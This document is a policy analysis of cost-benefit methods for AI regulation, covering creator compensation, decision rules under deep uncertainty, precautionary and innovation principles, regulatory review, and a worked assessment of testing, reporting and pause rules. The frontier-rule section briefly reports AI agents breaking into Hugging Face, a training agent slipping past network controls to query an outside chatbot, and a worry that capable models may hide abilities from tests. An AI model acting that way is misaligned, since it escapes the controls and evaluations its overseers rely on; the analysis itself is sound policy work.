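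Licence fees pay people for supplying data, not for losing work, so a photo library might receive a large fee while an illustrator with a small portfolio loses most of her commissions and gets almost nothing. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) models a further problem. When creators receive a share of the revenue from AI-generated content, they can earn money from AI even after their own sales fall, and they become better off as AI improves and takes more of those sales. In the model, payment raises total surplus but leaves consumers worse off. If the payments depend on how much each creator's data improves the AI, they may be too small to keep some displaced creators taking part.

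That may be a good outcome for a creator who mainly wants an income, but it is a poor one for a government that wants people to keep making and selling their own work. Ministers should therefore decide which of these goals to pursue before choosing a licence.

All these schemes have trouble separating losses caused by the rule from losses that would have happened anyway. An illustrator can't easily prove that she lost a commission because of a British copyright exception, since without it the client might still have used an image generator trained in California. A fund that required proof would pay almost nobody. Paying every illustrator whose income fell would be easier to run and arguably fairer, but it would cost far more than the losses the exception caused. It would amount to compensating people for AI in general, so the cost should not count against one rule.

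The timing of payment also determines who bears the risk. If developers pay creators a share of future revenue, creators receive nothing if that revenue never arrives. A fixed sum paid in advance protects creators, but a start-up may not be able to afford it. A government could pay the fixed sum and recover it later from profits, which would put the risk on taxpayers, who can bear it more easily than a freelance illustrator can.

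### People who do not answer consultations

Governments often learn about a rule's gains and losses by asking the people affected, but some have little reason to reply and others cannot. Suppose a rule's £60 million loss falls on 20,000 creative workers and its £100 million gain goes to 20 million AI users. Each worker loses £3,000, enough to make writing to the minister worthwhile, while each user gains £5 and probably never hears about the consultation. Officials could easily receive thousands of responses against the rule and almost none in favour, despite its net gain of £40 million.

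An analysis can leave out employees even when their jobs are at stake. Equitable Growth points out that American agencies must consult an official advocate for small businesses on most rules, but that workers have no equivalent. It also warns that analysts undercount effects on children, partly because children don't take part in the markets used to measure what people will pay. A rule on AI tutors would mainly affect children.

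Companies that don't exist yet can't comment on a proposed rule. Established AI firms speak for the industry, but they may favour an expensive testing or licensing rule if it keeps out competitors. Nobody objects on behalf of a start-up that would have made a cheaper product, or the customers who would have bought it.

The people missing from a consultation would not all favour AI. They include future workers, some of whom would have found jobs at new AI companies and some of whom would have become illustrators if the work still paid. They also include future victims of an unsafe model. Anyone can claim to speak for people who don't exist yet, so assessors should require the same evidence for claims about them as for claims about everyone else.

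Analysts can give each missing group its own row in the table of gains and losses, with estimates of its size, its income and how much each person stands to gain or lose. Viscusi wants every American agency to use the same income groups, so that none can choose the breakdown that suits it. He and a colleague did this kind of analysis for more than 200 toxic waste sites, using data on individual neighbourhoods, after officials told him it was impossible. Officials assessing an AI rule would learn more about consumers from a random sample of users than from an open consultation. For firms that have not been founded, the best available evidence is how earlier rules affected the number of new entrants, such as the fall in new apps after the GDPR.

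## Choosing and defending a rule when the numbers do not settle it

Even a careful assessment can leave a minister without a clear answer. Two analysts might agree on what a rule would cost and who would pay, but one might put the chance of an AI disaster at 1% and the other at 5%. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that frontier AI changes too quickly for a stable scientific consensus to form. Economists use the term "deep uncertainty" for cases where analysts cannot agree on probabilities, or even on the possible outcomes. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* calls deep uncertainty a major blind spot, because the usual techniques need probabilities that analysts can estimate with reasonable confidence.

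### Four ways to choose

In this invented example, a government can do nothing, pass a light rule that requires testing and reporting, or pass a strict one that requires a licence for every frontier model. The table shows the net benefit in each possible future, in billions of dollars:

| | AI modest and safe | AI transformative and safe | AI transformative and dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 10 | 100 | −400 |
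| Light rule | 9 | 95 | −200 |
| Strict rule | 5 | 50 | −50 |

Expected value is the method behind most of the sums so far. The analyst multiplies each payoff by its probability, adds up the row and chooses the highest total. Here are the totals if the modest future has a 50% chance and the dangerous one has either a 5% or a 1% chance:

| | Danger at 5% | Danger at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.50 × 10 + 0.45 × 100 − 0.05 × 400 = 30 | 0.50 × 10 + 0.49 × 100 − 0.01 × 400 = 50 |
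| Light rule | 0.50 × 9 + 0.45 × 95 − 0.05 × 200 = 37.25 | 0.50 × 9 + 0.49 × 95 − 0.01 × 200 = 49.05 |
| Strict rule | 0.50 × 5 + 0.45 × 50 − 0.05 × 50 = 22.5 | 0.50 × 5 + 0.49 × 50 − 0.01 × 50 = 26.5 |

The light rule is best if the chance of danger is 5%, but having no rule is best if it is 1%. If the chance of the modest future stays at 50%, the light rule is best whenever the chance of danger is between about 1.5% and 12.6%. The method assumes that these probabilities are meaningful. It also treats a dollar lost in a disaster as equal to a dollar gained in a boom, although people who have just lived through a disaster would probably need the dollar more.

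Maximin ignores probabilities and chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcomes are −400 with no rule, −200 with the light rule and −50 with the strict rule, so maximin chooses the strict rule. It would make the same choice even if the dangerous future had a one-in-a-billion chance. The choice also depends on whether the table includes the true worst case. If a strict rule might drive developers to a country with no safeguards, and the worst outcomes were then −450 with the strict rule, −400 with no rule and −250 with the light rule, maximin would choose the light rule.

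Minimax regret compares each payoff with the best one available in the same future. The shortfall is the regret, and the government chooses the option with the smallest maximum regret:

| | Modest and safe | Transformative and safe | Transformative and dangerous | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 10 − 10 = 0 | 100 − 100 = 0 | −50 − (−400) = 350 | 350 |
| Light rule | 10 − 9 = 1 | 100 − 95 = 5 | −50 − (−200) = 150 | 150 |
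| Strict rule | 10 − 5 = 5 | 100 − 50 = 50 | −50 − (−50) = 0 | 50 |

This again favours the strict rule. Unlike maximin, the method counts missed benefits as well as harm, but it still ignores how likely each future is. Another weakness is that adding an option the method rejects can change its choice among the others, even though their payoffs stay the same. Suppose officials add a fourth option, a subsidy for AI with payoffs of 12, 220 and −600. Its maximum regret is 550, so the method rejects it. But the subsidy raises the best payoff in the middle column to 220, which increases the strict rule's maximum regret to 170 and leaves the light rule's at 150, so the method now favours the light rule.

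Robust decision-making, a method associated with the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, starts from the options rather than the probabilities. Analysts test each option in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, find where it fails, and try to redesign it. The government might want at least 80% of the best available gain in both safe futures and a loss of no more than $100 billion in the dangerous one. None of the three options meets both targets. The light rule might meet them if officials added a trigger that made it strict when tests found a dangerous ability. Suppose this version gained $8 billion and $90 billion in the two safe futures and lost $80 billion in the dangerous one. It would then meet both targets, and it would also have the highest expected value at a 5% chance of danger, $40.5 billion, and the smallest maximum regret, $30 billion. The method depends on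 analysts having tested the futures that matter and on somebody being able to justify the targets. The result would also be much worse if the trigger came too late.

For most AI rules, expected value is probably the easiest method to defend, as long as the assessment shows the range of probabilities over which its recommendation holds. Maximin would rule out too many useful technologies. The size of each possible mistake also matters. Choosing the light rule costs the country about $1 billion more than having no rule if the true chance of danger is 1%, while having no rule costs $7.25 billion more than the light rule if the chance is 5%. A minister who can't tell whether the chance is 1% or 5% therefore has a good reason to prefer the light rule.

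### The precautionary and innovation principles

Campaigners and lobbyists tend to argue from principles instead of payoff tables. One of these, the precautionary principle, has several versions. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not postpone cost-effective measures for lack of full scientific certainty. In 1998, a group of scientists, lawyers and activists issued the stronger Wingspread Statement, which doesn't mention cost and places the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. The strictest versions forbid an activity until evidence shows that it will do no harm.

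Taleb (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, would reserve the principle for harms that could spread through a whole system and cause irreversible ruin, such as human extinction. This restriction avoids applying the principle to every new technology, but people still disagree about which technologies qualify. Taleb applies it to genetically modified organisms, whereas Weitzman thought modified crops were less worrying than climate change.

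In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that precaution is a general principle of international law, and that states therefore have a duty under the right to life to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. They admit that lawyers still debate the principle's exact content. Even if every court accepted the argument, a government would still have to choose whether to require reporting, testing or licensing.

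The innovation principle began as a response to the precautionary principle. From 2013, a group of industrial companies asked the European Union to assess and address the effect on innovation whenever it considered a new policy, and the European Commission later adopted a version of this. ITIF (2019) takes a stronger position on AI, arguing that policies aimed at hypothetical worst cases would slow its development and adoption. The OECD's *The PP and innovation* describes a related criticism, that precaution can have a "paralysing effect" on decisions.

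In their strongest forms, these principles plainly conflict. The strictest precaution looks only at the last column of the payoff table, while the strongest innovation principle almost ignores it. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, argues that the weak forms are compatible because both ask the government to count the cost of its possible mistakes. It might wrongly block a safe technology or wrongly allow a harmful one. Kaivanto borrows a formula from signal detection theory, which deals with separating real signals from noise:

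threshold = (chance it is safe ÷ chance it is harmful) × (cost of wrongly blocking it ÷ cost of wrongly allowing it)

The government should block the technology if the evidence is more times as likely to come from a harmful technology as from a safe one than this threshold. Suppose an AI system has a 5% chance of being harmful, and wrongly blocking it would cost $50 billion. A test flags 80% of harmful systems and 10% of safe ones. A flag is then eight times as likely to come from a harmful system, and a pass is about 0.22 times as likely. What the government should do depends on how bad the other mistake would be:

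| Cost of wrongly allowing the system | Threshold | Best decision |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 190 | Allow it, whatever the test shows |
| $350 billion | 2.7 | Allow it if it passes, block it if it doesn't |
| $10 trillion | 0.1 | Block it, whatever the test shows |

The first row corresponds to the weak innovation principle and the last to the weak precautionary one. In between, the government should keep watching and decide based on the evidence. The principles become incompatible when people treat one of the mistakes as infinitely bad, because the threshold is then zero or infinite and no evidence can change their decision. The public similarly splits into two camps if people stop trusting the tests, because people with thresholds below one will want to block the technology and those with thresholds above one will want to allow it.

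Kaivanto also points out that whether precaution is justified depends on the particular measure, since wrongly banning a model costs far more than wrongly requiring a report on it. This is a useful answer to anyone who invokes either principle without naming a measure.

The argument reconciles the two principles by turning both into cost-benefit analysis with a complete list of costs, so it doesn't help much if the dispute is about whether the chance of harm is 5% or 0.05%. Kaivanto accepts that interest groups will contest the numbers. The paper also concludes that general-purpose models are a poor fit for regulatory sandboxes, because their possible uses are too open-ended for anyone to list the costs of each mistake. An analyst who applied this formula to a rule covering all frontier models would face the same problem.

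### Objections to cost-benefit analysis

A common objection is that some things should not have a price, such as a life, an author's consent or an applicant's right to fair treatment. Economists reply that governments price them anyway. A minister who rejects a $1 billion rule that would save 50 lives has decided that saving a life isn't worth $20 million, even if nobody writes down the figure. This reply is strong for small risks to life, because a government can't spend without limit on every danger.

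Comparing costs and benefits works less well for rights. If software for ranking job applicants discriminated against women, few people would accept it on the grounds that employers saved more than the women lost. An analyst can treat the right as a limit on the options, first removing every option that allows unlawful discrimination and then comparing the costs and benefits of the rest. The assessment can still report how much the limit costs. Ministers or legislators have to choose which rights to treat this way, since calling every interest a right would leave nothing to compare.

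The other objection is that analysts neglect what they cannot count. *The Problem of Unquantified Benefits* finds that environmental assessments give an outsized role to fine particles and too small a role to toxic substances. Masur and Posner (2016), in *Unquantified Benefits and the Problem of Regulation Under Uncertainty*, warn that leaving benefits unquantified may lead to too much regulation as well as too little. Officials can use a benefit described only in words to justify any cost, or they can ignore it.

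In January 2026, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) illustrated the second danger when it stopped putting a monetary value on the health benefits of a rule on gas turbine emissions because the estimates were uncertain. According to *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* (Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi, 2026), the agency still reported the money businesses would save under the weaker final rule, but gave no figures for the resulting deaths or hospital visits. The costs were uncertain too, and the agency could have given a range for the benefits. Where even a range is impossible, break-even analysis is usually better than giving no figure.

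Critics disagree about which way the method is biased, but that doesn't show that it is balanced. The Center for Progressive Reform says it favours corporate interests, whereas the Mercatus Center's *Inflated Benefits in Agencies' Economic Analysis* argues that agencies overstate the benefits of their rules. A scientist with more than 30 years' experience of the EPA's work, writing in *Issues in Science and Technology* (2026), defends the agency's analyses but acknowledges that they are imperfect and have critics on all sides.

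Progressive critics have a reasonable case that cost-benefit analysis is biased against environmental rules, since a factory's filters are easier to price than an ecosystem. The direction of the bias is less clear for AI rules, because analysts can miss both the disasters a rule prevents and the products it keeps people from building.

### What reviewers accept in Britain and the EU

In Britain, the independent Regulatory Policy Committee checks departments' assessments and comments on the evidence, not on whether the policy is a good idea. It gives a red rating, meaning "not fit for purpose", if the assessment falls short on the reason for acting, the range of options (including the effect on small businesses), or the justification for the preferred option. Before September 2023, a department could also get a red rating for a poor estimate of the direct cost to business.

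A department can therefore pass without putting a monetary value on every effect. In its opinion on the Planning and Infrastructure Bill (2025), the committee accepted a mix of numbers and description as enough to identify the preferred option for one measure. The preferred option also need not have the best monetary total. In 2023, officials favoured a duty on AI regulators over cheaper voluntary principles, a choice that depended on benefits they had not valued in money. Officials still need to explain the gaps. Under the committee's guidance on proportionality, a department risks a red rating if it leaves out evidence and can't show that collecting it would have been disproportionate.

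This scrutiny seems to improve the documents. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *Why the RPC matters because independent scrutiny improves UK regulation* (2026) reports that more than 30% of assessments get a red rating at first, but fewer than 5% of final versions do. The committee is describing its own success, and a better document doesn't necessarily mean a better rule. Ministers can also go ahead after a red rating. The committee's *Evidence Parliament can trust* (2026) acknowledges a House of Lords committee's complaint that assessments are often poor or late.

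British courts look at how ministers reached a decision, not whether it was the right one. A department that considered the relevant evidence and explained why it could not put a monetary value on a harm is much better placed to defend its decision than one that gave a precise figure without a source.

The European Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board reviews draft impact assessments, and a proposal normally needs the board's positive opinion to proceed. Officials may describe effects in words if they explain why they could not quantify them. The board rejected the first draft of the AI Act's assessment in December 2020, then approved a substantially revised version in March 2021. It never reviewed the later duties for general-purpose models.

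### What reviewers and courts accept in the United States

Federal agencies send their significant rules to OIRA, the White House office that reviews regulations. Under Circular A-4, agencies may describe effects in words, but should give monetary values wherever reasonably possible. OIRA can ask for changes or return a rule, so it has more power than the British committee. But it works for the president, so it is less likely to obstruct a rule the president wants.

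American courts can overturn a rule that is "arbitrary and capricious", which in practice means that the agency did not reasonably explain it. They have been fairly strict about costs. In the mutual fund case, as The Regulatory Review recounts, the court told the Securities and Exchange Commission to choose between competing estimates and "hazard a guess". But in 2013 the same court accepted a rule on financial data even though the agency had described the rule's main benefit, helping to prevent another financial crisis, only in words.

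The difference between these cases is encouraging for anyone defending a frontier AI rule. An agency could probably leave the value of preventing a catastrophe unquantified if it explained why, but leaving the cost of testing unquantified would be a serious risk. The benefit also couldn't be trivial compared with the cost. In *Michigan v. EPA*, quoted in Legal Planet's *Is This the End of Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2026), the Supreme Court wrote that it would not be rational to impose billions of dollars in costs for a few dollars in benefits.

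### Could this analysis stop an American frontier AI rule?

In 2024, Wöhlke worried that agencies might count the cost of slower innovation more readily than the benefit of avoiding disaster. But after examining everyone who could block a rule, Wöhlke concluded that cost-benefit analysis is unlikely to be the reason one fails.

Wöhlke could not tell how often agencies drop their own rules because the analysis shows a poor result, but found signs that staff often write the analysis after choosing the rule. OIRA recorded only about 6% of rules as withdrawn during review and fewer than 1% as returned. Many analyses also lack the detail to show that a rule should be weaker. Agencies quantified at least some costs and some benefits for only 37 of 167 major rules sampled from 2015 to 2018. Courts overturn about 30% of challenged rules, but mostly for legal or procedural reasons.

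The evidence is limited, as Wöhlke says. Many of the conclusions rest on reading or speaking to between two and four people, and there was no frontier AI rule to study. Several things have also changed since then:

- In June 2024, the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws. An agency that wants to regulate frontier models under an old statute now has a harder time showing that it has the power, however good its economic analysis is.
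- OIRA has begun to review rules from independent agencies. In May 2025 it finished its first review of a Federal Communications Commission rule since 1982, according to Ballotpedia's *Completed OIRA review of federal administrative agency rules*.
- Fraas and colleagues argue that the "one-in, ten-out" offset requirement effectively replaces the comparison of costs and benefits with a comparison of costs and savings. The policy may be losing force, since CEI's *The Regulatory Plan needs a regulatory plan* reports that the White House now puts less emphasis on the ten-for-one target.
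- An October 2025 memo drops the analysis requirement for some repeals and sets a presumptive limit of 14 days for reviewing rules that an agency considers plainly unlawful, or 28 days for other deregulatory rules. A future administration could therefore remove an AI rule with much less work than it took to adopt it.

Wöhlke's main conclusion still looks right for a rule that the president supports. If the president opposes it, the offset requirement and OIRA review are both easy ways to stop it, even if the analysis is favourable. Careful analysis is still worth the effort because it helps a rule survive. The Regulatory Review's *Benefit-Cost Analysis Under Threat* argues that well-supported rules are harder to undo because courts demand reasons from an agency that wants to change course.

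Fraas and colleagues suggest that Congress ask one of its own agencies, such as the Congressional Budget Office, to estimate the effects of major rules and repeals. This would be particularly useful for AI because the agency writing a rule and the companies opposing it both have strong reasons to favour certain assumptions.

### Signs that officials started from the conclusion

Officials often know which option their minister wants before they begin an assessment. A reader can look for several signs that this shaped the result:

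- The alternatives are there to lose. If officials compare their preferred testing rule only with a total ban and with doing nothing, they have left out every serious competitor. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *Options* (2020) warns that an assessment with an inappropriate range of options is very likely to fail.
- One side has numbers and the other has adjectives, with no explanation of why. The EPA's turbine rule did this with costs and health benefits.
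- Officials changed their method, and the change produces the result. The Mercatus Center makes this complaint about an air pollution rule whose benefits came largely from a new way of calculating risk.
- Every doubtful assumption leans the same way. Five assumptions that are each 20% too generous, multiplied together, make a benefit about two and a half times too large.
- The sensitivity test stops just before the answer changes. In the payoff table, an official who tried chances of danger from 2% to 10% could report that the light rule always wins, without mentioning that it loses at 1%.
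- The minister announced the decision before the analysts finished. This can happen for good reasons in an emergency, and British departments may submit an assessment late for urgent measures, but the analysis then had little chance of affecting the choice.
- Nobody plans to check the forecasts. Before the Regulatory Policy Committee began publishing departments' records, they failed to evaluate more than 40% of regulations as planned.

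Any of these can also result from haste or missing data, so a single one proves little. A reader who suspects a problem can ask the officials which finding would have led them to recommend something else. If they can name one, such as a chance of danger below 1.5%, the reader can check whether the evidence rules it out.

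## A worked assessment of a frontier AI rule

Suppose Congress is considering three rules for frontier developers and asks an analyst to compare them:

- Developers must report safety incidents and internal test results to the government, and may not punish employees who raise concerns.
- An outside laboratory must test each frontier model before release, which delays the release by a month.
- Every American developer must stop training more capable models for a year.

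The analyst counts gains and losses to Americans over ten years. A real assessment would discount them, but this example does not, to keep the arithmetic short.

### What developers would do without a rule

Developers already do some of what these rules would require. In August 2026, OpenAI paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks. OpenAI explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and that early evidence suggested its next model, Astra, might reach the highest category of hacking ability in its safety framework.

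On 20 September, an agent in training found a gap in the network controls and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software caught this within 15 minutes, but stopping the work took two and a half hours, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026). OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. Including the August pause, the company had stopped some of its frontier work for about 25 days, though no law required it.

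OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and wrote that month in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. The company already uses outside testers for its most capable models.

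The government sometimes causes delays informally too. In June, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approved access customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026).

Existing laws already require much of what the reporting rule would. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable models must assess serious risks and report serious incidents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company complies with these laws and notes that its practices sometimes go further. A federal reporting rule would therefore add smaller costs and benefits than its text suggests.

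It is unclear whether the voluntary restraint will last. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). But OpenAI's leaders say the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" (reported in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). If its rivals keep going, OpenAI may become less willing to pause.

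The analyst should therefore use two counterfactuals, one in which the restraint lasts and one in which it fades. If half of AI's value comes from developers who would wait a month anyway, a testing rule adds an average delay of only two weeks. The rule also prevents less harm, because those developers would have found some of the same problems.

### Which figures have a source

The highest published estimate for a reporting rule is the technology executive's $815,500 a year per company, or about $12 million for 15 companies. The government also needs people who can understand the reports. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the American think tank IFP, argues for some preparation despite substantial uncertainty about the risks. It recommends at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates frontier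 models. Charging all of this to the reporting rule overstates the rule's cost, because the centre would also do other work, but the total is still only about $0.1 billion a year.

Most of the other inputs are assumptions:

| Input | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and government staff | $0.1 billion a year | Sourced, and probably too high |
| Outside testing | $0.5 billion a year | Assumed; enough for 15 developers to spend $33 million each |
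| Yearly growth in AI's benefits | $20 billion, $100 billion or $1 trillion | Assumed, but comparable with published estimates |
| Loss from a disaster | $1 trillion, $10 trillion or $100 trillion | Assumed |
| Share of the risk removed by reporting | 1% | Assumed |
| Share removed by testing | 6% | Assumed, from the earlier example of how tests find problems |
| Share removed by a year's pause | 50% | Assumed, and generous |

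The weakest rows are those for the share of risk removed. Nobody has measured any of these shares, so reporting break-even figures is safer here than reporting a net benefit.

### What a month's delay costs

If every new model arrives a month late, people always have the AI they would otherwise have had a month earlier. They lose whatever improvement that month would have brought:

annual cost ≈ length of delay in years × yearly growth in AI's benefits + compliance cost

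If benefits grow by $100 billion a year, a one-month delay costs 1/12 × $100 billion, or about $8.3 billion. Adding $0.5 billion for compliance brings the total to about $8.8 billion a year. If a disaster would cost $10 trillion (equivalent to a million deaths at $10 million a life), the rule has to reduce the annual risk of one by about 0.09 percentage points to cover its cost. It would need a reduction of about 0.02 points if benefits grow by $20 billion a year, and about 0.84 points if they grow by $1 trillion.

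The loss from delaying a new version of a technology depends on how fast the technology's benefits are growing, not on how large they already are. If a technology is worth $2 trillion a year but has stopped improving, delaying its next version causes almost no loss.

The $100 billion figure looks reasonable, perhaps a little low. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab estimates that American consumers' surplus from generative AI grew by $67 billion in the year to July 2026, excluding any gains to businesses. Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario adds $0.54 trillion to GDP by January 2030, or about $150 billion a year from mid-2026. Their substantial scenario adds around $0.8 trillion a year and their extreme one around $3 trillion, so even $1 trillion is not an upper limit.

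However, part of this growth comes from new users, who can start with models already on sale while a release is delayed. If new models account for only half the growth, a month's delay costs about $4.7 billion including compliance, and the required risk reduction falls to about 0.05 points.

The formula also assumes that the delay stays at one month. This is plausible if developers can train the next model while a laboratory tests the last one. If they have to wait for each test, the delays add up. With three releases a year, AI would be six months behind after two years, and the annual cost would be about $50 billion. The rule should therefore apply to release and not to training, unless the danger arises during training. That happened at OpenAI, where a test just before launch would have come too late to prevent either the break-in or the September incident.

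### More powerful AI raises the cost and the possible loss

It is easy to make this rule look terrible or excellent by choosing the two main numbers separately. Here is the required fall in annual risk, in percentage points, for each combination:

| Yearly growth in benefits | Loss of $1 trillion | Loss of $10 trillion | Loss of $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
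| $100 billion | 0.88 | 0.09 | 0.009 |
| $1 trillion | 8.4 | 0.84 | 0.08 |

Someone who expects AI to transform the economy but do only modest damage would use the bottom left corner, where almost no testing rule could pass. Almost any rule would pass in the top right corner, which is for someone who expects small benefits and catastrophic damage. The values in the two corners differ by a factor of nearly 4,000.

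Both positions are hard to defend. The abilities that make an AI system valuable, such as doing most of the work of a biologist or a programmer, would also let it help design a weapon or attack a power grid. More growth also means people depend on AI for more things, so a failure does more damage. If the possible loss rises with the benefits, the relevant figures are on the diagonal from top left to bottom right. The required fall is then 0.22, 0.09 or 0.08 points, which is a much narrower range.

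Benefits and harms need not be exactly proportional. AI could be economically important because it does routine office work, which creates few new dangers. It could also become very good at hacking without raising GDP much. But an analyst who uses a figure away from the diagonal should explain why benefits and harms would not grow together, rather than just assert that AI will be enormously powerful and that its risks are science fiction.

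The diagonal compares costs with losses but doesn't show whether testing still works. If more capable models are better at hiding what they can do, testing will remove a smaller share of the risk. If testing removes 6% of the risk, the rule breaks even at an annual risk of 3.6% in the modest case, 1.5% in the middle case and 1.4% in the powerful one. If it removes only 3%, the break-even risk in the powerful case rises to 2.8%.

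### Proposals to pace the frontier

The third rule, a year's pause, is stricter than most current proposals. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. The statement asks the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if this ever becomes necessary, rather than to stop development immediately.

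The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, goes further. It wants to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040, as Axios reported in *First look* (2026), and its plan includes a temporary pause agreed between the United States and China, according to Semafor. For the United States alone, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes making companies reserve minimum shares of their computing power for customers and for safety research. This is one of four options, which Gan (2026) sets out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*:

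- a temporary pause on more capable models, with all computing power serving customers
- minimum shares of computing power, for example 70% for customers and 25% for safety research
- a rule that developers may use only older models, for example nine months old, to do AI research
- a limit on the risk each company may create, for example a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month, as judged by outside assessors

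A 1% monthly limit would be far looser than limits in other industries, since it allows an 11% risk over a year. It would also be very hard to enforce, because assessors would have to measure a risk for which expert estimates differ by more than a factor of ten. The shares of computing power are easier to check, though a company could label ordinary research as safety research.

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a different proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people, and could pass each limit only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Constantin notes that the proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a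 company that broke the rules. Without these details, an analyst can't estimate the proposal's cost. Perplexity is also an imperfect measure of danger, because two models with the same score may differ greatly in how reliably they obey instructions.

According to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief, critics of the July statement worry that the companies would capture their regulator, that the signatories are naive about China, and that the industry is asking Washington to stop work the industry could stop itself. OpenAI's pauses show that a company can stop by itself for a few weeks. A longer stop is harder because a company that stops may lose customers and staff to the others. Axios describes this problem in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

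### When would rivals slow down by themselves?

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two companies that choose how fast to develop AI while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed. If AI gets ahead of safety, there is a risk of a disaster that ends both companies' profits. Starting from a point where capability and safety are level, the companies do better by slowing down together than by racing together if:

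annual risk from racing > (1 − speed of safety progress) × yearly growth in profits when both race

The model measures the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the fastest possible speed of AI development. If safety advances at 60% of that speed and racing would raise each company's profits by about 20% a year, slowing down together is better for both companies once the annual risk exceeds 8%. That is a very high risk for the public to accept, but the companies would race at any risk below it because they count only their own lost profits and not the harm to victims.

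The companies may keep racing even when both would be better off slowing down. In the model, they always race at low risk and won't keep racing at high risk, but either outcome is possible in between. A rule can help most in that middle range, where it could move both companies from racing to slowing down. It adds less when the risk is high enough that they would slow down anyway.

Secrecy makes cooperation harder because a company that hides its progress until release can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating more attractive. This is another argument for the reporting rule. If developers had to disclose their internal capabilities to a regulator, each could be more confident that the others were keeping to an agreement. The model is too simple to estimate the size of this benefit, and it includes only two companies, fewer than the real industry has.

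### What a year's pause would cost

The delay formula also works for a pause, but the result depends on how long the lag lasts. If benefits would otherwise grow by $100 billion a year, a one-year pause costs about $50 billion during that year, as AI gradually falls behind where it would have been. If it stays a year behind for the next nine years, that costs another $900 billion. To offset the $950 billion total, the pause has to reduce the chance of a $10 trillion disaster over the decade by 9.5 percentage points.

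Developers might catch up, though, because the supply of chips keeps growing during a pause. If they closed the gap steadily over three years, the total cost would be about $200 billion, and the required reduction would be only 2 points. But catching up quickly could bring back the danger the pause was meant to prevent, since developers would have less time to understand each new model.

What people do during the pause matters more than its length. Gan distinguishes between the risk of having a model in use, which builds up every month, and the risk of creating a more capable one, which builds up with each advance. A pause stops only the second. If today's models carry a 0.05% risk of disaster a month, a year-long pause adds about 0.6 percentage points of risk before developers reach the next level. The pause makes people safer overall only if it reduces later risks by more than those 0.6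 points.

In the main model, Gan asks whether a government can promise to limit both monthly risk and delay. In the scenario, developers would take 18 months at full speed to go from AI that can automate software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. The government allows another 12 months. Without protection, the final model would be 57 times as dangerous as the limit permits, so safety research has to halve the risk nearly six times. If each halving takes 2.9 months with all computing power devoted to it, the research takes about 17 months, which fits within the 30 available. If safety research were half as productive, it would take 34 months, and no policy could keep both promises.

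Under one policy that can work, a developer does safety research first and then follows its original development path. Computing power quadruples every year in the scenario, so a developer that starts a year late can keep to its old pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. At the lowest productivity for which Gan can show that this policy keeps both promises, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, and all of it over the first two.

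A fall in risk from 75% to 8% would be worth far more than the two years of AI services that customers would lose during the pause. But the 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and isn't an estimate, and Gan is clear that the results describe a scenario. If the risk at full speed were 2%, the pause could reduce it by at most 2 percentage points, and customers would still lose two years of services.

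*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) illustrates how the benefit depends on the starting risk. In its scenario, developers never pause, but they move computing power from customers to safety research early in the 18 months. Customers lose about two months' worth of average services. A starting risk of 75% falls to 51%, and a starting risk of 25% falls to 14%. In both cases the underlying monthly risk falls by roughly half. If the same proportion held at a starting risk of 2%, the policy would lower the risk by about 1 percentage point.

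The rule could still pass a cost-benefit test. If AI services were worth $500 billion a year, customers would lose about $86 billion, while a 1-percentage-point reduction in the chance of a $10 trillion disaster would be worth $100 billion. Moving resources into safety research might therefore achieve much of what people want from a pause, at a far lower cost. Gan also finds that safety research should take resources from capability research as well as from customers when capability research uses more than about 64% of a company's computing power. One frontier developer's accounts for 2026 show that at least 73% of its computing spending went to uses other than serving paying customers.

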